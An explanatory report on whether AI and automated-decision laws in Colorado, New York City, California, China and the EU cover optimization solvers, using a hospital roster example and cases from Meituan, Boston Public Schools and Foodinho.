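Colorado's 2024 AI law had a similar definition and would have imposed duties on high-risk systems, including in employment, but it never took effect. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, two months before the law's start date. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The new law defines "automated decision-making technology"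 instead of AI, and S fits that term much more easily.

### New York City's list of techniques

New York City's *Local Law 144* (2021) prohibits employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law covers tools that use machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or artificial intelligence to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that is used to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions.

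The roster example falls outside the law whichever version the employer uses, because the law defines an employment decision as screening people for hiring or promotion, and the roster only assigns shifts to existing staff.

The example becomes relevant if A, B and C are applicants, the hospital has one early post and one late post, and the table's first two columns measure how badly each applicant fits each post. S and R both reject C, but S gives B the early post and A the late one, for a total of 6, while R does the reverse, for a total of 9.

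The council didn't define the four techniques in its list. S fits most plausibly under "data analytics", since operations researchers often call optimization "prescriptive analytics". It could also count as "artificial intelligence" in the textbook sense. The same applies to H and Q. R is harder to include, because it would qualify only if finding the lowest number in a table counts as data analytics. The solver with learned predictions (L) and the end-to-end model (N) both clearly use machine learning.

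### How the city's rule removes the solver

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) then defined the four terms together, in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), as techniques that meet two conditions.

The technique must generate a prediction or a classification. DCWP defines a classification as "an assignment of an observation to a group". S assigns each applicant to the early post, the late post or neither, which could count as classification if the definition is read literally. That reading is not obvious, though, because DCWP's own examples are groupings by skill or aptitude.

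S fails the other condition, which requires a computer to identify, at least in part, the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters "in order to improve the accuracy of the prediction or classification". In S, the hospital supplies the measures of fit and decides how much each one counts, and the solver only looks for the lowest total. Some commercial solvers can tune their own search settings, but they do this to find an answer faster, not to improve the accuracy of a prediction. H, Q and R fail for the same reason.

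A hiring scorecard based on logistic regression probably meets the definition, even if analysts choose the inputs by hand, because the computer sets the weights. DCWP joined inputs and importance with "and", which could mean that the computer must help to identify both, but the words "at least in part" make that reading less likely.

An earlier, even narrower draft also required developers to refine the inputs and parameters through cross-validation or with training and testing data, as the law blog Byte Back explains. DCWP removed this condition to expand the definition's scope. The change helps cover an employer who fits a regression once on all its past data and never tests it, but it makes no difference to S.

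DCWP says a tool that passes the technical test is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. National Law Review takes this to mean that the law likely covers a tool only if its output is the most significant or only factor. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law applies to screening at any point in the hiring process, not only to the final decision, but it doesn't apply to searching a resume bank for people who haven't applied.

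| Version | Statutory list | Rule: prediction or classification | Rule: computer identifies inputs and weights | Covered if the hospital follows the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | Doubtful | Arguable | No | No |
| S, H and Q | Arguable | Arguable | No | No |
| L | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the predicted fit | Usually |
| N | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

L is only "usually" covered because coverage depends on the weights. If the solver's objective contains only a learned model's prediction of each applicant's fit, that prediction drives the decision. But if the solver minimizes the sum of four equally weighted terms (predicted fit, salary, commuting distance and notice period), the prediction has no more weight than any other criterion. One could argue that the solver's final recommendation is itself the simplified output and that the hospital relies on it alone, but this works only if the recommendation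 counts as a classification and one assesses the whole pipeline instead of the learned part.

The audit calculation doesn't depend on the technical test. An auditor divides the number of people selected in each group by the number who applied, then divides that rate by the highest group's rate. In one of DCWP's examples, a tool selects 44 percent of Black applicants and 52 percent of white applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The same arithmetic works for S or R, since it needs only the list of applicants and the results. The technical test limits how many employers need an audit, but it doesn't affect whether one would be possible or useful. Applicant C can end up without an audit just because the hospital chose the numbers itself.

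### Tools defined by their role in a decision

California's privacy regulations take the other approach and cover any technology that applies computation to personal information and thereby replaces, or "substantially" replaces, a human decision, according to the definition quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker. The duties apply when a business uses such technology for a "significant decision". Mayer Brown (2026) notes that this includes the "allocation or assignment of work for employees", which describes the roster example almost exactly.

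The table of costs is personal information because each row belongs to a named worker. All six versions use computation. The remaining test is whether the program replaces a human decision, which depends on the ward. Under the regulations, a tool does not replace the decision if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result.

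| | Texas | California, roster posted without review | California, manager properly reviews the roster |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | Unclear | Covered | Not covered |
| S, H and Q | Probably AI | Covered | Not covered |
| L and N | AI | Covered | Not covered |
| Practical effect for C | Almost none | Notice and access to information | None under these rules |

Mayer Brown also lists a right to opt out, but the regulations make an exception for assigning work if the tool works as intended and doesn't discriminate unlawfully. An opt-out would be awkward for a roster because moving one worker changes somebody else's shift.

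California's regulations have been in force since 1 January 2026, but their duties for decision-making technology start on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California's privacy law covers only certain businesses, so a nonprofit hospital would normally be exempt. Colorado's law can apply to a tool that doesn't replace a human decision-maker.

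Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, a system falls within the definition if its output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome, for example by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending". S can meet this test even when a manager reviews every roster. If the decision is consequential, the review that takes S outside California's rules would therefore not take it outside Colorado's definition.

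Most rosters probably don't involve a consequential decision. Colorado excludes low-stakes decisions, including "routine scheduling", but only if they don't materially influence matters such as compensation. If the night shift paid a large premium, the choice of who gets it could count as a consequential decision about pay. C would then have benefited from the decision, and A or B, who missed the premium, would have the right to an explanation and a human review. Because that right depends on the effect on pay, it wouldn't help a worker whose only complaint was having to sleep during the day.

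Colorado's law also has some duties that fit S badly. A vendor must describe the categories of data used to train the tool, but S has no training data. The requirement for human reviewers is more useful because they need access to "the principal factors used to generate the output", which for S would be the objective function and the constraints.

### Algorithmic pricing

Laws on algorithmic pricing depend even less on method. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, enacted in 2025, defines an algorithm as a computational process that uses rules to define a sequence of operations. R would qualify, as would nearly every other program. But the law covers only prices that an algorithm sets using a consumer's personal data, and it generally requires sellers to disclose this practice.

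California's Assembly Bill 325, a collusion law in force since the start of 2026, defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology that two or more persons use and that draws on competitors' data to influence a price or commercial term. Software is only one example of a methodology, so a shared formula on paper could count.

Suppose a hotel chain uses an integer-programming solver to set its room rates. If the solver uses only the chain's own bookings, grouped so that no guest is identifiable, neither New York's law nor California's applies. New York's law can apply if the solver sets higher rates for individual guests because of their past purchases. California's law can apply if rival chains use the same solver with each other's rates as inputs. The data and the use determine whether either law applies, so nobody has to decide whether the solver infers.

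### Spreadsheets, calculators and solver add-ins

Definitions this broad would cover a lot of office software, so drafters usually exclude some products by name. An employer can run S as a spreadsheet add-in that reads the nine costs from nine cells and fills nine more with zeros and ones. Whether an exclusion for spreadsheets covers this use depends on the exclusion's conditions.

| Law | Exclusion | Effect on an add-in whose answer the employer simply adopts |
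|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Tools that don't support decisions and don't materially affect people, with calculators and spreadsheets as examples | Probably not excluded, but S fails the technical test anyway |
| California privacy regulations | Listed software, provided it doesn't replace human decisions | Not excluded |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Calculators; spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning | Probably not excluded |

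As worded, New York City's exclusion covers spreadsheets only as examples of tools that neither support decisions nor materially affect people. A spreadsheet add-in that rejects applicants does both, so the exclusion doesn't apply to it.

California's condition is the clearest. During the rulemaking, one commenter argued that a company's decision based solely on a calculator, "while perhaps not advisable", should be out of scope. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA), which wrote the regulations, rejected this argument. It explains in *FSOR Appendix B*, its published replies to comments, that without the condition, businesses could get around the rules by using one of the listed tools to replace a human decision. According to the National Law Review, an earlier draft gave the example of a spreadsheet that determines who gets promoted. The final text omits the example but keeps the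 condition.

S meets one of the two conditions of Colorado's spreadsheet exclusion because it uses no machine learning. But the exclusion is better read as covering spreadsheets in which a person does the analysis that leads to the decision, and here the add-in does that analysis. A vendor could still argue that S meets the other condition, because a person has to analyze the ward to set up the costs and constraints.

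The machine-learning condition adds a technical test to a law that otherwise doesn't need one. If the spreadsheet estimates the costs with a regression, someone must decide whether regression is machine learning, and lenders in the EU face much the same dispute. Colorado places no condition on calculators, so a vendor might be tempted to market its product as a "roster calculator". A court would probably look past the name, but California's wording makes the attempt pointless.

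### Burden, certainty and coverage

Businesses have mostly argued for narrower definitions. Commenters told the CPPA that its definition would include common, decades-old tools, such as inventory systems and software for calculating routine bonuses. Some wanted it to cover only systems that make final decisions using machine learning. The concern about cost is reasonable, because an employer with hundreds of small programs would have to find out how people use each one. A test like New York City's lets the employer set aside every program without a learned component. In Colorado, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that the state had published no quantitative analysis of what compliance would cost.

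The OECD's wording is harder to apply with certainty than New York City's. An engineer can usually tell from technical documents whether a computer set a model's weights, but not whether S "infers". Texas's definition is uncertain for solvers, and its limits on employment make it of little use to workers.

Effect-based laws avoid that problem because a vendor gains nothing by proving that its product is or isn't AI. The CPPA, for example, deleted its definition of AI from the draft regulations to simplify them. One commenter worried that companies would then escape the rules by claiming that their algorithms were "actually AI", whereas the usual worry is that companies will claim their products aren't AI. The agency replied that the rules apply to any technology that replaces human decisions, including AI.

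It is less certain how much human review takes a tool outside the rules. California's earlier draft covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, but the final text requires it to "substantially replace" them. Some commenters called this a serious weakening because people tend to rely too much on automated systems. They said a token reviewer might be enough to avoid the rules, and compared this to how businesses had avoided New York City's Local Law 144. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) answered that a business can't certify itself out of coverage and that reviewers must spend the time needed to analyze the output.

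That answer is only partly convincing for an optimizer. With three workers, a manager can compare all six rosters in a few minutes. With twenty, nobody can check whether the solver found the lowest-cost one. The manager can still, for example, notice that C has worked nights for a month and ask whether the costs are fair. But the posted roster won't show a later investigator whether the manager thought about it for an hour or just clicked "approve".

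Colorado's lower threshold reduces this problem, because a brief human review doesn't end coverage, but it requires someone to decide when an output is more than a trivial factor. The state's draft rules of 6 October 2026 would presume material influence in some cases. Crenshaw wants the state to narrow that presumption to match the statute, while the privacy group EPIC and two other organizations have asked for stronger rules. The dispute shouldn't matter much for a roster that a solver produces and a manager seldom changes, because the solver's influence is hard to deny. Whether the roster affects pay enough to count is likely to be harder to settle.

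## China's rules for scheduling and dispatch algorithms

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation cover scheduling algorithms by name and never mention AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with three other agencies on 31 December 2021, and they took effect on 1 March 2022. Some online providers therefore have legal duties in China for the solvers they use, whether or not those solvers infer. The rules apply only to online services, so they probably don't cover a solver that makes a hospital's roster.

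### Article 2 and its five types of algorithm

Article 2 of *互联网信息服务算法推荐管理规定* (国家互联网信息办公室, 2021) lists five types of "algorithmic recommendation technology": those that generate or synthesize content, make personalized recommendations, rank and select items, search and filter, or schedule and decide (调度决策). *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, the English version by Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), calls the last type "dispatching and decision-making". "Recommendation" here covers more than video feeds. China Justice Observer also gives the example of gig platforms such as the food-delivery company Meituan, which schedule people's tasks and hours.

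The types describe an algorithm's job, not its method. Suppose A, B and C are delivery riders, the three shifts are three orders, and the costs are minutes of travel. All six versions of the tool then assign orders to riders, so all six are dispatching algorithms. Article 2 sets no minimum complexity, and its list ends with "other such algorithmic technologies", which weakens any argument that the hand-written rule (R) is too simple to count as "technology".

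The OECD nevertheless includes the provisions in its database of AI policies. Someone who knows the provisions only from that database could easily assume that an algorithm must be AI for them to apply.

### Optimizers that stay outside

Article 2 also requires that the algorithm provide information to users and that it do so as part of an internet information service in mainland China. An exact solver (S) can meet both conditions in one business but not in another.

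| Use of the solver | Covered by the 2022 provisions? |
|---|---|
| A platform assigns orders to riders through an app | Yes |
| An agency's app offers shifts at many hospitals to temporary nurses | Probably |
| A hospital assigns its own staff and posts the roster on a wall | No |
| A factory decides the order in which its machines process jobs | No |
| A vendor licenses the solver to other companies | Not the vendor, but perhaps its customers |

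Article 20 probably does not cover an employer's internal roster, such as one a hospital sends to its nurses through an app. The article mentions platform orders, and its duty applies only to providers of algorithmic recommendation services. This case is harder, though, because the article covers companies that provide "work dispatch services" to workers, and the app arguably does that.

As a hospital employee, C therefore gains nothing from these rules, but California's privacy regulations can cover a roster an employer makes for its own staff.

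### Duties to users and workers

A covered company must tell users clearly that it uses such an algorithm, and publish the algorithm's basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanisms. It must offer either a version that doesn't target users' personal characteristics or a convenient way to switch the algorithm off. If the algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests, the company must explain it and bear any legal liability. It must also provide a channel for complaints, with a stated time limit for replies.

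Some of these duties seem written for people watching videos. A viewer who switches off recommendations can still search for a film, but a rider who switches off dispatching might get no orders, because the company must then immediately stop providing the service. The other option, dispatching that doesn't use personal characteristics, could also hurt some riders, for example if beginners normally get easier orders.

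Article 20 fits delivery riders better. Companies that dispatch work must protect workers' pay, rest and other lawful rights, and must "establish and perfect" the algorithms that govern order allocation, pay, working time, and rewards and penalties. The English translation mistranslates 订单分配 (order allocation) as "sign-on and allocation" and 奖惩 (rewards and penalties) as just "rewards", so someone reading only the English could miss that the article applies to fines for late deliveries.

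The provisions also set no fine of their own for breaching Article 20. A company that breaks the rules on disclosure, user choice, complaints or filing, for example by failing to display its filing number, can receive a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses, or the case is serious, it risks a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. Authorities must instead handle breaches of Article 20, such as an algorithm that leaves riders no time to rest, under other laws.

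### How a filing works

Companies must file an algorithm with the regulator only if their service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which the provisions don't define. A delivery app doesn't obviously shape public opinion, but software that directs millions of riders could be said to mobilize them. Three logistics companies had filed by August 2022, perhaps because officials read these criteria broadly or because the companies were being cautious.

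For a company that dispatches riders, the procedure has these steps:

1. Within ten working days of starting the service, it enters its name, the form of service, the field of application and the type of algorithm in an online system. It also submits a self-assessment report and the text it plans to make public.
2. The national or provincial regulator checks whether the file is complete. If so, it must register the algorithm within 30 working days, assign a number and publish the filing. If something is missing, it must refuse within the same period and explain why.
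3. The company displays the number prominently in its app or on its website, with a link to the published information.
4. If the filed information changes, the company updates it within ten working days. If the service ends, the company cancels the filing within 20.

Registration depends on complete paperwork, so a filing number doesn't show that anyone has found the algorithm fair. Services that have to file must undergo a separate security assessment, and regulators can inspect any covered service and order corrections.

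Platforms state the type of algorithm on the filing form, and the type can stay the same when the method changes. A platform that replaced its exact solver with a trained model (N) would still have a scheduling algorithm, though it might have to revise its self-assessment. Such changes do happen. *Data-Driven Optimization for Meal Delivery*, which appeared in April 2026, presents a reinforcement learning approach to assignment and routing at Meituan.

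### What the companies disclosed

*境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), the registry's list for August 2022, contains 30 algorithms, of which 17 make personalized recommendations and three handle scheduling or decision-making. Meituan's entry gives the purpose as calculating when an order should arrive and matching it with a rider. The entry for Fengniao, the delivery service of Meituan's rival Ele.me, describes an algorithm that coordinates the orders and riders in an area and gives each order to a rider who has enough time and is going the right way.

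The remaining entry comes from the parcel company Cainiao, whose algorithm only predicts when a parcel will arrive. It doesn't assign anything, so the category is wider than optimization. (The filing numbers show the category too. In all 30, the fifteenth digit matches the type, and 5 means scheduling and decision-making.)

None of the registry entries gives an objective function, a constraint or a method, so readers can't tell from the registry alone whether Meituan uses R, S or N.

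Freshippo (盒马), a grocery chain, published a longer notice for its riders. The company says it estimates delivery times from the number of boxes and orders, the type of order, the weather and the roads. It then assigns orders to riders who have a convenient route, enough time and a reasonable load. New riders get easier orders, and human dispatchers can reassign a batch when conditions require it. The company also says it never makes the shortest delivery time its algorithm's goal.

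This describes the objective in much more detail, but it still omits the weights. A rider can't work out how many extra minutes of travel the company would accept to spare someone a heavy load, or check that speed isn't the main goal. The notice also has a line for the algorithm's filing number, but the company left it blank.

The lack of detail reflects problems with the filing system as well as individual companies' choices. A Chinese study of the filing duty, *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* (刘, 2025), finds that the legal nature of filing is disputed, the limits of what companies must file are unclear, and there is no proper mechanism for public disclosure.

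### How Meituan's dispatcher chooses a rider

Meituan's engineers have published far more about its dispatcher in an operations research journal than the company put in the registry. According to *Meituan's Real-Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms Build the World's Largest Minute-Level Delivery Network* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the company had more than five million active couriers and delivered over 60 million orders a day. At first, people assigned the orders. Then a greedy program assigned them one at a time, much as R does. As order volume grew, this became too slow and service got worse, so Meituan switched to heuristics that assigned orders in batches, and later to a citywide system that combines optimization with machine learning.

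These changes could have brought the software within the definition of AI under the EU Guidelines, while all three automated phases would have counted as dispatching algorithms under China's provisions.

The current system runs every 30 seconds in each city and has to find an assignment in under ten seconds, before the couriers have moved too far. It works in three stages.

It starts by predicting the route each courier would take with a new order added. A greedy procedure builds a route, and a local search then improves it by moving stops earlier or later. This finds the best route within ten milliseconds in 97 percent of cases. Meituan had originally written the objective function for this step by hand, from distance and lateness, but couriers often took other routes. The system now learns the function from their past choices. It assumes that a courier picks route $r$ with probability

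$$P(r)=\frac{e^{-g(r)}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-g(r')}},$$

where $g(r)$ is the route's cost, a weighted sum of features such as distance, delivery time, complexity and the courier's preferences. A route that costs 1 less than another is about 2.7 times as likely. Training adjusts the weights to make the routes that couriers really took as probable as possible.

The next stage scores each possible match between an order and a courier. One score measures how late the order would be, and another how much distance it would add. The system combines the goals using weights that change during the day. For each goal, it compares a target $U$, based on past performance, with the current value $f$, and updates the weight $\eta$ by

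$$\eta_{\text{new}}=\gamma\max(U-f,\,0)+(1-\gamma)\,\eta_{\text{old}}.$$

With $\gamma=0.2$ and an old weight of 0.5, a goal that falls short of its target by 1 gets a new weight of 0.6, and a goal that has met its target drops to 0.4. Managers can raise the targets for the goals they care about most, which increases those goals' weights. Because the targets reflect the company's priorities, an inspector would learn more from them than from the search algorithm.

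The last stage assigns the orders to couriers, who may each carry up to five at once. Matching 100 orders one-to-one takes roughly $100^2$, or 10,000, variables, but allowing five orders per courier takes roughly $100^6$, or a trillion. The system therefore splits the problem into rounds in which each courier gets at most one order. Each round is an assignment problem, like the roster example, that a standard exact method can solve. A model sorts the orders into rounds. It was trained to imitate solutions from tabu search, a metaheuristic that keeps a record of recent moves to avoid repeating them.

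The dispatcher combines pieces that resemble R, S and simulated annealing (H) with several learned parts. Overall, it is closest to the solver with learned cost predictions (L), because changing the learned route model can change who gets an order. It would very probably be an AI system in the EU, but in China the classification does not affect whether the 2022 provisions apply.

Liang and colleagues report that since 2019 the system has cut the average delivery time by about 21 percent and the distance a courier travels per order by about 24 percent, and that it saves about $230 million a year. These are the company's own before-and-after figures, so they may also reflect other changes in those years. The gains were much smaller in controlled tests of two components. For example, adjusting the weights automatically raised the share of on-time orders by 0.33 percentage points in five cities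 and cut travel distance by 0.92 percent.

The largest possible fine under the provisions, 100,000 yuan or about $15,000, is tiny compared with those savings.

### What officials asked for and what platforms changed

Shorter deadlines can endanger couriers, even if shorter routes can help them. Sina's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports that the industry's average delivery time fell by ten minutes between 2016 and 2019. It also reports that 117 traffic accidents involving parcel and food delivery killed nine people and injured 134 in Shanghai in 2017. The figures don't show how many of these accidents were related to deadlines. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that couriers want a safe environment, but the two scores they describe measure lateness and distance, not safety.

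Officials have mostly responded by regulating the deadlines, penalties and working hours around the optimizer. Under *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, guidance on rest and pay for platform workers, companies agree with unions or workers' representatives on a maximum working day and a maximum stretch of continuous work. When a worker reaches either limit, the system should suggest a rest and stop sending orders for a while. A developer can add this pause to an integer program as a hard constraint that sets $x_{ij}=0$ for every new order $j$ when rider $i$ has reached either limit.

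Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes government guidelines from April 2026 that call on platforms to make their algorithms more transparent. Platforms must also hear from unions and workers' representatives when they change the rules for allocating orders, setting prices or estimating delivery times.

By September 2026, platforms had changed several of those rules. In late July, parts of Suzhou got a "red-light clock stop", which adds the time a rider spends at traffic lights to the delivery window. Meituan, Taobao Flash Sale and JD later promised to try it in parts of Beijing. Platforms had also reduced or removed penalties for late deliveries and begun to show customers a range of arrival times instead of a precise time. Xinhua's *From deadlines to rest stops* (2026) quotes a rider in Tianjin whose usual 30-minute windows grew to about 50 minutes in heavy rain.

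None of these changes requires a new search method. Suppose a rider has 30 minutes to deliver an order and takes 33, including four minutes at red lights. The delivery is three minutes late under the old rule, but the new rule allows for the time at red lights, which makes it one minute early. The dispatcher could have chosen the same rider by the same calculation under either rule.

Longer delivery windows could do much less to ease the pressure on riders if the dispatcher uses the extra time to assign another order. Xinhua is a state news agency, and most of its evidence comes from companies and a few riders, so these reports are more reliable on what the platforms announced than on how well the changes worked.

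### The draft rules of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, China's labor ministry published draft rules for workers in "new forms of employment", such as delivery riders and ride-hailing drivers. *China Unveils First Nationwide Labor Rules to Protect Gig Economy Workers* (Tang, 2026) reports that the draft has 54 articles and that the ministry took comments until 8 November.

The draft treats an algorithm as a kind of workplace rule. Its "labor rules" include company regulations, algorithms and standard contract terms that a company uses to organize work (郭, 2026, *让数千万人走出算法之困，新就业形态迎首部专属规章*). Under this approach, a platform couldn't avoid the duties by replacing a neural network with a solver, or the solver with printed instructions.

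*首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (刘, 2026) describes a principle called 算法取中, roughly "taking the middle", under which companies may not base general performance assessments on clearly abnormal data or on data from rule-breaking. Suppose four riders cover the same route in 18, 29, 30 and 31 minutes, and the fastest ran two red lights. The company could not use the 18 minutes to set everyone's deadline. This rule matters most for learned systems like L and N, but a planner who typed the 18 minutes into S would break it too.

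Companies would also have to explain the relevant algorithms to workers, including the factors the algorithms use. A person would have to review the facts before a company stopped sending a worker orders, banned an account or claimed a large sum in compensation, except in major public emergencies. Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Landmark Gig Worker Labor Rights Rules* (2026) adds that companies would have 48 hours to investigate and answer complaints about pay, hours, performance reviews or bans.

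The human-review rule sensibly excludes ordinary dispatching, since nobody could review 60 million assignments a day, but it may miss many smaller penalties. 财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者，将迎来权益保障新规* (2026) describes a rider who reached a shop and found it open but not accepting delivery orders. The rider canceled, and the platform fined the rider 50 yuan and rejected the appeal because the evidence didn't show the shop's details. That fine is probably too small to require human review in advance. The rider would have a better chance under the draft's ban on abusing fines, or under the complaint procedure, which requires a reply from a human according to *新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (张, 2026).

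The draft excludes people who run their own business through a platform. It also wouldn't help the hospital's night-shift worker, because it covers only platform work.

### Generative AI and the next revision

China's 2023 measures on generative AI cover services that generate content such as text and images for the public. Assigning an order to a rider isn't that kind of service, so the measures don't cover S, H or the quantum annealer (Q). If a platform added a chatbot to explain assignments to riders, the measures might apply to the chatbot, but the solver would remain under the 2022 provisions. The two sets of rules share a filing procedure, and Asia Growth Partners, a consultancy, traces the filing requirement in the generative AI measures to the provisions on recommendation algorithms.

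A pending revision could bring the two subjects closer together. In July 2026, the internet regulator consulted for a second time on changes to its general rules for internet information services, which date from 2000. According to 第一财经's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026), the draft adds a section on "intelligent information services", meaning internet information services that use AI technology. The section covers recommendation algorithms and the protection of workers directly connected with platform services, as well as the labeling of AI-generated content.

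Putting those subjects under a heading about AI could make the protection for workers narrower than it is under the 2022 provisions. If the final text protects workers only where a service uses AI technology, a platform that assigns orders with an exact solver would have a reason to argue that its solver isn't AI. The 2022 provisions would still cover the platform while they remained in force, but their article on workers has no fine of its own.

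## People affected by optimization tools that AI laws leave out

In China, a courier has the same rights whether the platform dispatches orders with an exact solver or a neural network. In the EU, part of a worker's protection depends on the method used, because the AI Act applies only to AI systems. Other EU laws apply regardless of the method. So far they have done more for couriers than the Act, whose high-risk duties for employment don't start until December 2027. But they do much less for someone like C, who is rostered for nights at a hospital.

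### What the AI Act requires for a high-risk roster

The employment category in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI systems for recruiting people, for decisions on their terms of work, promotion or dismissal, and for monitoring and evaluating them. It also covers AI systems that allocate tasks based on individual behavior or personal traits.

Whether the roster example belongs there depends on the nine costs. Standard overtime rates probably wouldn't bring it in, but costs based on behavior would, for example if the employer raises the cost of B's early shift from 3 to 6 because B often arrives late. B then works nights. (The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never ones that profile people, and a cost derived from someone's punctuality record probably involves profiling.)

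Tomić and Štimac (2025), in *Pinning Down an Octopus*, name risk assessment, data governance, documentation and transparency among the Act's main duties. For a high-risk roster made by the exact solver (S), the most important ones would be these:

| Duty | Who has it | What it would mean for S |
|---|---|---|
| Identify and reduce risks | Vendor | Check, for example, whether some workers always get the nights |
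| Govern the data | Vendor | Only test data, since S has no training data |
| Document the system and build in logging | Vendor | Describe the objective function and constraints |
| Provide for human oversight | Vendor and employer | A competent person can change the roster |
| Inform workers and their representatives before use | Employer | B learns that the tool exists |
| Explain a decision that significantly affects someone | Employer | B can ask what role the tool played |

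If S is not an AI system, none of these duties applies, even though B works nights for the same reason.

The classification matters much less for most software, because the Act imposes few duties on most AI systems. *Empfehlungen für innovationsfreundliche Klassifizierungsregeln in der KI-Verordnung* (2023), by appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, assessed 106 business applications under the 2021 draft. It classified 44 as low-risk, 19 as high-risk and one as possibly prohibited, and found the other 42 unclear. Nine of the ten personnel tools were high-risk. Excluding a solver that assigns shifts from the definition can therefore deprive workers of protection, while almost nobody loses any if the solver only plans warehouse stock.

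Some of the unclear cases came from the wording on employment. appliedAI complained that the draft didn't define a "task" or explain how allocating one differs from recommending one. The 2024 Act doesn't define the word either, so a vendor can dispute both whether a shift is a task and whether its solver is AI.

### Boston's school start times

In 2016, Boston's public school district held a national competition for a better way to plan its bus routes, and a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won. *Bus Routing Optimization Helps Boston Public Schools Design Better Policies* describes the team's algorithm, which assigns students to stops, combines the stops into routes and assigns buses to the routes. The algorithm reduced the district's bus fleet by 7 percent in the summer of 2017.

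The district also used the team's work to choose when each school should start. Start times affect bus routing because one bus can serve several schools in a morning only if they start at different times. A district official put the number of possible arrangements at 1.8 octodecillion (1.8 × 10⁵⁷), which matches three possible start times for each of 120 schools.

Officials wanted high schools to start later so that teenagers could sleep longer, and elementary schools to finish before dark. Under the plan, the share of high schools starting after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to 94 percent, according to WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017).

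The new schedule would also have almost removed a racial disparity in early starts, but more Black and Latino children would have started early than before. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) reports that 10 percent of white elementary students started before 8 a.m. under the old schedule, compared with 31 percent of Black and 27 percent of Latino students. Under the new one, just under half of each group would have started that early.

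The School Committee approved the plan unanimously on 6 December 2017, and families saw the new times the next evening. Start times would have changed at 105 of the city's 125 schools (WBUR, 2017). Seventeen schools, mostly for younger children, would have opened at least two hours earlier. The Henderson School, which teaches children with serious medical needs alongside other students, would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15, although the district had promised exceptions for schools like it. One three-year-old there, who used a feeding tube and traveled with a nurse, already needed almost two hours to get ready.

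A petition gathered more than 4,500 signatures within days. Civil rights groups objected that the change would disrupt jobs and raise childcare costs, according to Boston Magazine's *Boston Public Schools Won't Change Start Times in 2018*. On 22 December, Superintendent Tommy Chang withdrew the plan in a letter that the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke* (2017) reprints. Chang still thought the schedule met its academic goals but admitted that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. The district kept using the algorithm for bus routes.

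The method is unusually well known because the MIT researchers Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin published it in 2019, more than a year after the protests. It uses integer programming for the routes and local search for the start times. Under the EU Guidelines, the route planner would resemble S and probably count as AI. The search for start times would resemble simulated annealing (H), which probably doesn't count.

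In this case, though, the definition would have made little difference. The Act's high-risk uses in education include assigning people to schools, grading them and monitoring them during exams, but not choosing when a school opens. A neural network that set the same times would not have been subject to the high-risk duties either.

The objections were about what the district had set the program to do. A modeler could have added a constraint that no school's start time may move by more than an hour. That would have protected the Henderson School and the 17 schools with the largest changes, but it would probably have required more buses or fewer late-starting high schools. Parents could force the district to reconsider because an elected city government was involved, the times were public and thousands of families learned of them on the same evening. Workers on a weekly roster seldom have any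 of these advantages.

### Shifts and orders at Foodinho

Foodinho runs the delivery platform Glovo in Italy. The country's data protection authority, Garante Privacy, has ruled against it twice, in 2021 and 2024. The second investigation began after a courier died in a road accident in Florence and an automatic message then said that the courier's account had been deactivated.

The platform used one system to decide who could book shifts and another to assign orders during them. Couriers booked shifts twice a week, and those with a higher "excellence score" could book first. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) gives the formula's four criteria, each measured from 0 to 5 over the last 28 days of work, and the weights for Florence:

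$$\text{score}=0.45\,d+0.33\,r+0.17\,h+0.05\,s,$$

where $d$ reflects the number of deliveries, $r$ customers' ratings, $h$ work at peak hours and $s$ whether the courier turned up for booked shifts. Peak hours were generally three hours at dinner on Saturday and three on Sunday. A courier with 4 on every criterion scores 4. A courier who is just as good but can never work weekend evenings gets 0 for $h$ and scores 3.32.

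The company also stretched the results to fill the whole scale. If the lowest value among a city's couriers was 4 and the highest was 5, a courier with 4.2 ended up with 1 out of 5. Small differences could move someone a long way down the queue. Foodinho said couriers chose their shifts freely, but Garante Privacy found that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day, which left low-scoring couriers fewer chances to work.

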